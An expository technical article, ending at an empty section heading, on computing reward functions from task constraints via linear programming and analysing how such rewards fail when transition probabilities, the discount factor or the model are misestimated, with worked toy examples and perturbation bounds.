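# How rewards computed from task constraints respond to changes in transition dynamics, discount factor and model error

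## How a reward is computed from a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a number, called a reward, after each step and gradually learns to act in the way that collects the most reward over time. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Designers mostly write it by hand, for instance giving +1 for reaching a goal cell in a maze and −1 for stepping into a fire, and then check the resulting behaviour, which is sometimes not what they intended.

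A designer can also write down the task first, as a list of constraints on behaviour, and then solve for a reward function that satisfies them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed how to do this for small environments that the designer knows completely, and proved that for some tasks no solution exists. A reward function computed this way is a synthesised reward. Its values depend on the environment's transition probabilities and discount factor, which the computation takes as inputs. If the designer estimated either wrongly, or if the environment changes later, an agent may maximise the synthesised reward perfectly and still fail at the task.

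### Environments, policies and values

In this section, an environment is a Markov decision process without its reward function. It has finite sets of states S and actions A, a start state s₀, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities T, where T(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward functions R(s, a) considered here are Markov in the same sense.

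A deterministic policy π picks one action for each state, so there are |A| to the power |S| such policies, or more than a million for ten states and four actions. The value of a policy, V^π(s₀), is the total reward it collects on average from the start state, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. This reduces a reward ten steps away to about a third of its original size at γ = 0.9 and to less than a thousandth at γ = 0.5. Abel and colleagues treat γ as part of the environment, as do Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, whereas many practitioners treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm.

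The whole method rests on one identity. Let the occupancy ρ^π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s:

ρ^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a | s₀, π)

The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all states and actions, of R(s, a) times the probability of being in s and taking a at that step. Multiply by γ^t, add over all t, and swap the order of the two sums:

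V^π(s₀) = Σ_{s,a} R(s, a) ρ^π(s, a) = R·ρ^π

Value is therefore a dot product of two vectors with |S||A| entries each. The environment and the policy determine ρ, and the designer chooses R. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) uses the same identity for the related problem of learning a policy from an expert's demonstrations when the true reward is unknown.

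A toy environment makes this concrete. It has two states, left and right, and two actions, a₁ and a₂, and either action moves the agent to the other state. The agent starts on the left. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes a₁ on the left and a₂ on the right, and name the other three policies in the same way. The agent is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ²) discounted visits, and on the right at the steps between, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 the occupancies are:

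| Policy | a₁ on left | a₂ on left | a₁ on right | a₂ on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| π₁₂ | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| π₂₁ | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| π₂₂ | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

Each row sums to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A policy's occupancies define a point in a space with |S||A| dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the points for all policies form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, so policies that randomise between actions fill in the region between the deterministic ones. A reward function is a direction in this space, and it ranks policies by how far they lie along that direction.

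### Three kinds of task

The simplest task specifies one policy that must be optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, point out that this makes expressibility trivial, since every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function. They also think the requirement is too weak. Learning algorithms rarely find an optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies sensibly.

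Abel and colleagues consider three richer kinds of task. A set of acceptable policies is a list of deterministic policies that should all be optimal, while every other policy should be worse. A policy ordering is a list of comparisons between policies ("π₁ above π₂", "π₃ level with π₄"), which may leave out some pairs. A trajectory ordering compares finite sequences of states and actions from the start state by their discounted return. It suits instructions with deadlines, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point within twenty". A reward function realises a task in an environment when the policies' start-state values, or the trajectories' returns, satisfy all the task's constraints.

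The standard reading of a set of acceptable policies requires them to tie exactly for the highest value. Abel and colleagues also define a looser "range" version, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a strictly higher value than every unacceptable one. If every policy except π₂₂ is acceptable in the toy environment, some rewards satisfy the range version but none satisfies the standard one. For example, a reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ satisfies the range version, giving π₁₁ a value of 10, π₁₂ a value of 5.26, π₂₁ a value of 4.74 and π₂₂ a value of 0. The standard version fails because a tie between π₁₁ and π₁₂ requires the two actions to earn equal rewards on the right, and a tie between π₁₁ and π₂₁ requires them to earn equal rewards on the left, so π₂₂ would tie with the rest. It is worth checking which version a paper uses, since *The syntax and semantics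 of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the 2021 results with only the range version.

### The linear program

A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, and standard solvers handle large ones quickly. Because value is R·ρ, any comparison between two policies is linear in R. Linear programs were used earlier to find rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward from observed behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early method by Ng and Russell that took an expert's policy and used a linear program to find a reward that made the policy optimal and maximised the total gap between the best and next-best action across states.

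For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure of Abel and colleagues runs as follows.

1. List the "fringe": every policy outside the acceptable set that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy.
3. Pick one acceptable policy as a reference, with occupancy ρ_ref. For every other acceptable policy g, write the equality R·ρ_g = R·ρ_ref.
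4. For every fringe policy f, write the inequality R·ρ_f + ε ≤ R·ρ_ref.
5. Treat ε and the entries of R as unknowns, and find the values that satisfy all these lines with ε as large as possible.
6. If the largest ε is above zero, return R. Otherwise return the answer that no reward function realises the task.

The margin ε is the smallest amount by which the reward satisfies the strict constraints. It must be positive, initially to rule out the reward that is zero everywhere, which satisfies any list of equalities and non-strict inequalities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces this difficulty back to the first formulation of the inverse problem.

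If π₁₁ is the only acceptable policy in the toy environment, the fringe is π₁₂ and π₂₁. Subtracting rows of the table reduces each of the two inequalities to a condition on the reward gap in a single state, meaning the reward for a₁ minus the reward for a₂. The gap on the right times 4.74 must be at least ε, and so must the gap on the left times 5.26. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, neither gap can exceed 2, so the largest achievable margin is 2 × 4.74, or about 9.47. Rewards of +1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂ achieve this margin.

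The program does not include π₂₂, which differs from π₁₁ in both states. Leaving it out is safe and keeps the program small. The policy-improvement theorem implies that any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without the start-state value ever falling. A path of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because it would have to step onto the fringe, where values are lower. The optimal policy it reaches is therefore acceptable. A path that starts from an unacceptable policy also ends in the acceptable set, so it must pass through a fringe policy on the way in. That fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy, and every acceptable policy is better than the fringe policy, so every acceptable policy is also better than the starting policy.

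With ten states and four actions, a single acceptable policy has 30 neighbours, against more than a million policies in all. (Abel and colleagues bound the fringe by |A| times the number of acceptable policies. That leaves out a factor of |S|, since a policy can change in any of its states, but the count stays polynomial.)

Policy orderings need no fringe, because each comparison becomes one constraint in the program. For trajectory orderings, a simpler vector replaces ρ, holding γ^t for the state and action at step t. The running time is polynomial in the length of the input for all three kinds of task, but this depends on letting rewards take any real value. Abel and colleagues show that if rewards must come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, even deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt there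 is one.

### Why rewards need a bound

The toy calculation assumed rewards between −1 and 1. Without some such limit, the fifth step has no solution because ε can grow forever. If R satisfies every constraint with margin ε, multiplying R by 1,000 also multiplies every value and every difference between values by 1,000. The policies keep the same order, but the margin becomes 1,000ε. The algorithm that Abel and colleagues print has no limit on R, so anyone who implements it has to add one. Sowerby and colleagues do so in a closely related program, which keeps each reward between −1 and 1. Their program also requires the target action to beat every other action in every state, whereas Abel and colleagues consider only the start state.

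Once there is a bound, the margin ε is the least by which an error in the environment must change some difference in value before a strict constraint can fail. Two rewards that realise the same task can have very different margins. Sowerby and colleagues compare three rewards in a corridor of 60 states, with γ = 0.95, where the agent should always move right. All three make moving right optimal, but they differ in the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A reward of +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere has a gap of about 0.0024. A penalty of −1 per step has a gap of about 0.0485, twenty times larger, and combining the two gives 0.0509.

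Raw margins are hard to compare across discount factors because the largest possible margin depends on γ. With rewards between −1 and 1, two policies can differ in value by at most 2/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this maximum is 20, and the margin of 9.47 in the toy environment is nearly half of it. At γ = 0.5 the maximum is 4, and the best margin for the same task is 1.33, a third of it.

### Tasks that no reward can express

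Take the toy environment once more and ask for a policy that chooses each action in exactly one state. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, and the fringe is π₁₁ and π₂₂. From the table, the rows for π₁₂ and π₂₁ add up to the same vector as the rows for π₁₁ and π₂₂. Whatever R is, then,

V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂)

and the two policies on the left cannot both be worth more than the two on the right. The largest ε is zero, and the program correctly returns no reward. The looser range version fails for the same reason. So does the trajectory version, in which the agent takes two steps and should use a different action at each.

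Abel and colleagues, who gave this example, explain that if a₁ is optimal on the left, it stays optimal whichever optimal action the agent takes on the right. Any Markov reward that makes both mixed policies optimal therefore makes the uniform ones optimal too. They also prove that the problem remains even if the designer can choose T or γ along with R. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a reward and a threshold can separate good policies from bad ones exactly when the convex hull of the good policies' occupancies does not intersect that of the bad policies' occupancies. In this example, the two hulls intersect at their midpoints.

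The task is coherent, and Miura expresses it with two reward functions, each with a minimum discounted total. One gives 1 for every use of a₂ and must total at least 2. The other gives −1 for every use of a₂ and must total at least −8. At γ = 0.9, the discounted counts of a₂ under the four policies are 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10, so only the two policies that use both actions meet both minimums. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a policy ordering of the same form, with a random start state. Markov rewards cannot induce that ordering, but reward machines (rewards with a small memory) and linear temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences of events) can.

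Another kind of failure arises when a task distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Their occupancies are identical, so every reward gives them the same expected return. This failure does depend on T. The task "π₂₁ and nothing else" has a reward in the toy environment, but none in a variant where the agent never leaves the left state.

Abel and colleagues sampled tasks at random in small environments and found inexpressible ones in nearly every setting. Abel and Ho say, informally, that every finite environment has such a task. That claim is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others always expresses the task.

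### Where the transition probabilities and the discount factor enter

The list of acceptable policies mentions neither T nor γ, and the fringe depends only on the states and actions. Both quantities come in at the second step, through the occupancies. Syed and colleagues write down the equations that tie them together, the Bellman flow constraints. For each state s, with the sum on the right running over all states s' and actions a,

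Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 if s is the start state, otherwise 0) + γ Σ_{s',a} ρ(s', a) T(s | s', a)

In words, the discounted visits to a state are the visit at the start, if there is one, plus γ times the visits that flow in from elsewhere. Every coefficient in the program for policies is a solution of these equations, so changing one transition probability can alter the coefficients of many constraints. For trajectory orderings, the coefficients are powers of γ. T determines which trajectories can happen and how often, but it does not affect their returns.

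The designer gives the agent a table of |S||A| numbers that does not include the T and γ used to compute them. The agent then ranks policies by R·ρ', where ρ' comes from its actual environment. In the toy environment, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the weights on the left and right states from 5.26 and 4.74 to 1.33 and 0.67, so the left state goes from counting slightly more than the right to counting twice as much. A strict inequality may survive such a change if its margin is large enough, but an equality between acceptable policies has no margin, so even a small change can break it. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer knows T and γ exactly. Their program can take in constraints from several known environments at once, but they leave the case where the designer does not know the environment precisely to future work.

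## Exact calculations: where a fitted reward stops working

In a small environment, we can calculate how far the transition probabilities or the discount factor can change before a synthesised reward fails. The example below is not from a published source, but readers can check all its numbers by hand.

A robot arrives at one of two decision points, A or B, and chooses between two actions. If it chooses "near", it immediately gets an adequate part from a nearby shelf (outcome N). If it chooses "far", it reaches a distant shelf one step later and finds a better part (outcome F) with probability p, or an empty shelf (outcome D) otherwise. The designer believes that p is 0.9 at A and 0.7 at B, and wants the robot to choose far at A and near at B. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Rewards depend only on the outcome, and each lies between −1 and 1. The letters N, F and D also stand for these rewards.

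Rewarding only outcomes rules out a reward of +1 for choosing far at A or near at B and −1 for the other two choices, which would realise the task at every p and every γ. That reward copies the designer's policy, so the agent would follow that policy even in conditions where the designer no longer wants it. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) uses rewards on states for a similar reason: how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so a reward for the action is of little use once the dynamics change.

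The designer's values of p may well be wrong. According to *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019), people who apply Markov decision models mostly compute optimal strategies from transition probabilities that differ from the true ones, and often leave out unlikely events.

### Solving for the reward

Measured at the decision point, near is worth N and far is worth γ(pF + (1 − p)D). The factors γp and γ(1 − p) are the discounted probabilities of reaching F and D, so they play the part of occupancies. With the numbers filled in, the two constraints are:

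far at A: 0.81F + 0.09D − N ≥ ε

near at B: N − 0.63F − 0.27D ≥ ε

Adding the two inequalities cancels N and leaves 0.18(F − D) ≥ 2ε. Since F and D can differ by at most 2, the margin ε cannot exceed 0.18. Reaching 0.18 requires F = 1 and D = −1, which makes far worth 0.72 at A and 0.36 at B. N must then be 0.54, which is 0.18 from both values. No other reward within the bounds achieves this margin.

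Abel and colleagues' program compares policies from a start state instead. They point out that one can always add a start state that leads to any chosen distribution over the other states. If it leads to A and B with equal probability, every gap is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the best reward is unchanged.

### Changing one number at a time

With F = 1 and D = −1, far is worth γ(2p − 1). The agent therefore chooses far whenever

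γ(2p − 1) > 0.54

and every failure point of this reward follows from that inequality. At γ = 0.9 it becomes p > 0.8. The task fails at A if p there drops below 0.8, because the agent switches to near. It fails at B if p there rises above 0.8, because the agent switches to far. In both cases the designer can be wrong by up to 0.1.

If both probabilities keep their original values and only γ changes, far is worth 0.8γ at A, so the agent chooses it there only if γ is above 0.675. At B, far is worth 0.4γ, which is below 0.54 at every discount factor, so near remains the better choice. Changing γ can therefore break the task only if γ is lowered.

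An engineer could lower γ from 0.9 to below 0.675 without meaning to change the agent's choices. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that in some applications γ is an artificial parameter, which engineers introduce to reduce the variance of gradient estimates or to make a learning algorithm converge. Lowering γ to 0.6 to steady training would make far worth only 0.48 at A, and the trained agent would choose near at both points.

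Behaviour does not change between failure points. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates a classical result that, for a fixed reward in a finite environment, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. Here there are two segments, divided at 0.675. Below that value the optimal policy chooses near at both points, and above it the optimal policy is the one the designer wanted. A test at γ = 0.7 would therefore show perfect behaviour without revealing that the failure point is close.

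Leaving an event out of the model can remove much of the margin without causing a failure. Suppose the designer ignores the chance of D at A and solves the program with p = 1 there. The best reward is then N = 0.63, F = 1 and D = −1, with an apparent margin of 0.27. In the real environment, where p at A is 0.9, far is worth 0.72 and beats near by only 0.09. The agent still behaves as intended, but with a third of the computed margin.

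### Changing two numbers at once

Testing each parameter separately overstates how much change the reward can tolerate. Lowering p at A from 0.9 to 0.85 makes far worth 0.7γ and raises the threshold that γ must exceed from 0.675 to about 0.771. The task still holds if only γ drops from 0.9 to 0.75 (far is worth 0.6) or if only p drops to 0.85 (far is worth 0.63). If both drop, far is worth 0.525 and the agent chooses near.

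The same can happen at B when γ rises. With p = 0.78 at B, far is worth 0.504 at γ = 0.9, which is below 0.54. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.554, and the agent switches to far. Raising γ alone is harmless, but it means a smaller error in p at B is enough to make the agent switch.

A change in γ can also offset a change in p. If p at A falls to 0.79, the task fails at γ = 0.9 but holds at γ = 0.95. A is safe above the curve γ(2p − 1) = 0.54, and B is safe below it. A designer who knows only that p is accurate to within 0.1 and that γ will stay above 0.675 cannot conclude that the task will hold, because some combinations within those ranges lie on the wrong side of the curve. General bounds on how much combined error a margin can tolerate require a different kind of argument.

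The frequency of visits matters too. Suppose the agent arrives at A nine times out of ten and the program measures margins from the start state. Making the two margins equal then requires 0.9 times the gap at A to equal 0.1 times the gap at B. The gaps still add up to 0.36, so they become 0.036 at A and 0.324 at B, with N = 0.684. The task now fails at A when p drops below 0.88. This leaves the least room for error at the decision the agent faces most often, which is probably the opposite of what a designer would choose.

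### What makes the reward brittle

Without the constraint at B, the problem disappears. The program then returns N = −1, F = 1 and D = 1, with a margin of 1.9. Under this reward, far is worth γ and near is worth −1, so the agent chooses far at A for every p and every γ. This happens because the empty shelf earns the same reward as the better part. Even if p at A fell to 0.1, the agent would keep making the trip. That is fine if the task is simply to choose far at A, but not if the designer wants far only because it usually works. The task leaves out that reason, and the solver cannot supply it.

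The constraint at B rules out this solution. Near must be worth more than far at B and less than far at A, and the two points differ only in p. F must therefore be greater than D, so that the value of far rises with p, and that value must cross N between p = 0.7 and p = 0.9. The distances from the crossing to 0.7 and 0.9 add up to 0.2, so the task itself prevents any reward on outcomes from absorbing an error of more than 0.1 at both points.

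The sensitivity to γ comes instead from how the solver chooses among rewards, since the reward with N = 0, F = 0.25 and D = −1 avoids it entirely. Far is then worth 0.125γ at A and −0.125γ at B, so the agent chooses correctly at every positive γ. At γ = 0.9 the crossing in p is still at 0.8, but the margin is only 0.1125, so a solver that maximises the margin rejects this reward and picks one that fails below γ = 0.675.

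Maximising a gap of this kind is common. Ng and Russell's early method did so, and according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019), later algorithms by Abbeel and Ng and by Ratliff and colleagues use the same principle. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) uses a linear program to maximise the reward gap between an expert and a deliberately inferior policy. The near/far example shows that the reward with the largest gap in one environment is not always the one that best tolerates changes to that environment.

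A reward can also be far more sensitive to γ than the one the solver picked. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment with three states, where the agent can go from the first to the last directly or through the middle one. They add γX to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract X from the second. Under γ, these changes cancel, so the policies keep their order. Under another discount factor γ', the value of the detour shifts by (γ − γ')X, which can be arbitrarily large if X is unbounded.

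The same adjustment works on the near/far example if the designer may also attach a reward to setting out towards the far outcome. With X = −20, that reward is −18, and F and D rise to 21 and 19. At γ = 0.9, far is still worth 0.72 at A and 0.36 at B. At γ = 0.89, it is worth 0.512 at A, and the task fails.

| Reward | Margin at γ = 0.9 | Task holds for |
|---|---|---|
| N = 0.54, F = 1, D = −1 | 0.18 | γ above 0.675 |
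| N = 0, F = 0.25, D = −1 | 0.1125 | every positive γ |
| N = 0.54, F = 21, D = 19, and −18 for setting out | 0.18 | γ between about 0.891 and 0.909 |

At γ = 0.9, all three rewards produce the same behaviour for every value of p, so observing the agent there would not tell them apart. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 does set the last one apart, because dividing all its numbers by 21 to meet the limit reduces its margin to less than 0.009. The limit is less useful for choosing between the other two, since the reward with the smaller margin works at more values of γ.

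### Exact ties

So far each decision point has had one correct action. Suppose instead that near and far must be equally good at A, while near must still be better at B. The constraint at A becomes the equality N = 0.81F + 0.09D. Substituting this into the constraint at B gives 0.18(F − D) ≥ ε, so the best reward is N = 0.72, F = 1 and D = −1, with a margin of 0.36.

The margin has doubled, but the task now fails after any change in p at A. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.901, far is better by 0.0018. If p falls to 0.899, near is better by the same amount. Changing γ alone also breaks the tie. The margin does not reflect this because ε appears only in the strict constraints, so a designer who reads it as a measure of safety would be misled.

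Some combinations of changes preserve the tie. For example, at p = 0.95 and γ = 0.8, far is again worth exactly 0.72. These combinations lie on a curve, and an estimation error would produce one only by coincidence.

Grand-Clément and Petrik give the general reason for this in the case of the discount factor. A policy's state values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values. A nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, so two policies have equal values either at every discount factor or at only finitely many.

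The same argument applies to transition probabilities because they enter the same equations. Researchers who verify probabilistic systems use a closely related argument. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) describes how they compute the probability of reaching a state as a ratio of polynomials in the unknown transition probabilities, to find the parameter values at which a system meets its specification. If p is the only unknown, a tie again holds either everywhere or at isolated values.

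Some ties hold at every p and every γ. For example, if the robot can reach the distant shelf through either of two doors, with the same rewards and the same chance of success, the two actions always have equal value. The tie lasts as long as each change affects both doors equally, so it breaks if one door starts to jam. Other ties hold at every p but only one γ. With F = D = 1 and N = 0.9, near and far are equally good at A for every p, but only when γ = 0.9. That reward also makes them equally good at B, so the constraint at B rules it out.

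The range version of the task, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, is much less fragile, so it is the better choice when the designer does not need them to tie. Suppose either action is acceptable at A, only near is acceptable at B, the agent reaches the two points equally often, and the reward is still N = 0.72, F = 1 and D = −1. The worst acceptable policy has a higher value than the best unacceptable one as long as the gap between near and far at A, in either direction, is smaller than the gap of 0.36 at B, which is true for every p at A above 0.7.

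### Which tasks depend on which parameters

Policy constraints depend on both T and γ through the occupancies, but how much this matters depends on the task. In the toy environment with a left and a right state, either action moves the agent to the other side. If a₁ earns 0.8 on the left and 1 on the right, and a₂ earns nothing, then the policy π₁₁, which always takes a₁, is optimal at every positive γ. Skalse and Abate state the general principle that the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal if the agent's actions never affect where it goes next, because the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

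In the same environment, changing the discount factor can break a required policy ordering even though π₁₁ remains the best policy. Suppose the task requires π₂₁, which takes a₁ only on the right, to have a higher value than π₁₂, which takes a₁ only on the left. Their values are γ/(1 − γ²) and 0.8/(1 − γ²), so the ordering holds only if γ exceeds 0.8. At γ = 0.9 the values are 4.74 and 4.21, but at γ = 0.5 they are 0.67 and 1.07, so the order reverses. Requiring a ranking of inferior policies therefore adds constraints that can fail.

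Changing the transition probabilities can also reverse this ordering. If each action fails to move the agent with probability q, the ratio of visits to the right state to visits to the left state falls from γ to γ(1 − q)/(1 − γq). At γ = 0.9, this ratio drops below 0.8 once q exceeds about 0.56, and π₁₂ overtakes π₂₁.

Constraints on trajectories avoid this dependence because a trajectory's return involves γ but not T. In the toy environment, taking a₂ and then a₁ gives rewards of 0 and then 1, while taking a₁ and then a₂ gives 0.8 and then 0. The discounted returns are γ and 0.8, so the first sequence has the higher return only if γ exceeds 0.8. The policy ordering fails at the same point, but the threshold for trajectories does not depend on q.

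Long delays make trajectory constraints more sensitive to γ. A reward of 1 after ten steps is worth more than an immediate reward of 0.3 only if γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.3, so γ must be above about 0.887. If a designer fitted these rewards at γ = 0.9, lowering γ by little more than 0.01 would make the immediate reward worth more.

The transition probabilities still determine which trajectories can occur. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a trajectory possible if every transition in it has positive probability. If p at A rises to 1, the trajectory that ends in D becomes impossible, and a constraint that mentions it no longer affects the agent. A change that makes a new trajectory possible is more worrying, because the designer may never have ranked that trajectory, and its return is then whatever the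 reward function happens to give.

Because a reward fitted to a trajectory ordering is independent of T, it can also lead the agent to act against the designer's wishes. In the near/far example, a natural trajectory ordering puts "far, ending in F" above "near", and "near" above "far, ending in D". The best reward for this ordering is N = 0, F = 1 and D = −1, with a margin of 0.9, and it satisfies the ordering at every p and every positive γ. An agent that maximises this reward chooses far whenever p is above 0.5, so it chooses far at B, where the designer wanted near. The trajectory ordering ranks the three results but doesn't specify how likely F must be before the trip is worth the risk. The policy task specifies that threshold, which is the part that an error in p can upset.

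## Perturbation bounds: how much error a margin absorbs

The near/far example has few enough uncertain numbers that its failure points can be worked out by hand. An environment with ten states and four actions has 40 rows of transition probabilities, one for each state-action pair, which is too many to plot the region where a reward still works. A perturbation bound instead gives an inequality that limits the errors in T and γ. If they are small enough compared with the margin ε to satisfy it, every strict constraint still holds.

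### The exact effect of a transition change

Fix a policy π and a reward R(s, a), keep γ the same, and let the transition probabilities change from T to T'. Write V and V' for the policy's state values before and after. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting the old equation from the new one cancels the rewards. With a = π(s), what remains is

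V'(s) − V(s) = γ Σ_{s'} [T'(s' | s, a) − T(s' | s, a)] V(s') + γ Σ_{s'} T'(s' | s, a) [V'(s') − V(s')]

This is itself a Bellman equation in the new environment. The unknown is the change in value, and the first term on the right plays the part of the reward. Since a policy's value is the dot product of reward and occupancy, the solution at the start state is

V'(s₀) − V(s₀) = γ Σ_{s,a} ρ'(s, a) Σ_{s'} [T'(s' | s, a) − T(s' | s, a)] V(s')

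So the change in value is γ times the new occupancy, times the change in transitions, times the old values. A transition error matters only if the policy visits the affected row, and only if the error moves probability between states of different value. (A reward that also depends on the next state adds a term, because the expected immediate reward changes too.)

Swapping the two environments gives a version that is also exact and uses the old occupancy and the new values. The designer knows only the old occupancy and old values, but using these together gives a good estimate when the model error is small, because the omitted term shrinks with the square of that error.

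This identity implies an inequality known in reinforcement learning as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's work on efficient exploration. For problems of fixed length, the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) breaks the difference into one error per time step.

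### A condition on the transition probabilities

Suppose every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax. Let d be the largest L1 change in any row, where a row's L1 change is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. We can derive a condition on d from the identity in three steps.

1. Both versions of a row sum to 1, so adding a constant to V has no effect on the inner sum. That sum is therefore at most d times half the range of V, a step that *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also uses. Values lie between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so half their range is at most Rmax/(1 − γ).
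2. The occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the value of one policy changes by at most γ·Rmax·d/(1 − γ)².
3. A constraint compares two policies, which may move in opposite directions, so the gap between them can shrink by twice that amount.

Every strict constraint therefore survives if

d < ε(1 − γ)² / (2γRmax)

The condition does not require knowing which rows are wrong, but it does not cover exact ties. The tolerance it gives is proportional to ε, so there is no single tolerance for all rewards, and some misspecification theorems rule out any such tolerance.

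### A condition on the discount factor

Changing γ to γ' leaves the expected reward at each step alone and changes only its weight, from γ^t to γ'^t. If every reward has the largest possible size, these changes in weight add up to the difference between 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ'), times Rmax. A policy's value therefore moves by at most

Rmax·|γ − γ'| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ'))

and every strict constraint survives if this is below ε/2.

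If T and γ are both wrong, change T first and γ afterwards, and add the two effects. The constraints hold as long as

2γRmax·d/(1 − γ)² + 2Rmax·|γ − γ'|/((1 − γ)(1 − γ')) < ε

This allows for any interaction between the two errors.

### Why the guarantees are so small

The near/far reward has a margin of 0.18 at each decision point, with γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1. The first condition gives d < 0.001. Changing p changes two entries of a row by the same amount, so p may move by 0.0005. The second condition allows γ to move by about 0.0009. The true tolerances are 0.1 in p and 0.225 in γ (downwards), which are 200 and 250 times the guaranteed values.

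The identity shows where the factor of 200 comes from. Only the row for choosing far is uncertain. The agent uses that row once, and the two outcomes it leads to are worth 1 and −1. An error of Δp therefore changes the value of far by 0.9 × 2 × Δp, which reaches 0.18 exactly when Δp is 0.1. The general condition has none of this information, and each piece of it widens the guarantee:

| What the calculation uses | Guaranteed change in p |
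|---|---|
| Only ε, γ and Rmax | 0.0005 |
| All values lie between −1 and 1, not −10 and 10 | 0.005 |
| The agent uses the uncertain row at most once, not for ten discounted steps | 0.05 |
| Only one of the two actions uses that row | 0.1 |

The discount bound is loose for similar reasons. It allows for two policies that earn the largest possible rewards, of opposite sign, at every step forever. In the example, near gives its reward immediately, so its value does not depend on γ, while far has an expected reward of 0.8 one step later. The gap at A therefore changes by 0.8 times the change in γ, while the bound allows about 200 times the change in γ.

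A better proof could not greatly loosen the general condition, because in some environments an error not much larger than it allows changes the best action. Suppose an agent can stay in one state forever and earn 1 per step with action a₁ or 0.982 per step with a₂. At γ = 0.9 these are worth 10 and 9.82, so the margin is again 0.18. The designer believes the agent cannot reach a pit where it would earn −1 per step forever. If a₁ actually drops the agent into the pit with a probability of just over 0.001 per step, a₂ becomes the better action. The guarantee of 0.0005 is about half this threshold, and it has to cover this environment as well as the robot's.

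Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of environments to show that their bound on one policy's value is the tightest possible. The older proof lets misplaced probability accumulate at every step without limit, so the total can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an L1 error of 0.1, the older bound on the change in value is 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Theirs is about 83. For small errors the two bounds are nearly equal, so the correction helps little when a designer has a small margin. In the near/far example, it raises the tolerance in p by less than half a percent.

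Some large changes do almost no harm. A proof in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) includes a case where every action leaves the agent where it is with probability α and otherwise works as before. All policies then keep the same order as in the original environment with a lower discount factor of γ(1 − α)/(1 − γα). If every action fails half the time at γ = 0.9, this equivalent discount factor is about 0.82. The L1 change in a transition row can be as large as 1, a thousand times the limit in the near/far guarantee, but the reward still realises any task that it realises in the original environment at a discount factor of 0.82.

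A designer who has a model can therefore do much better than the general condition by computing V and ρ and applying the identity to the rows in doubt. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) takes a step in this direction with a version of the lemma that weights each row's error by how often the policy visits it, so errors in rarely visited states count for little.

### Discount factors at which a task holds

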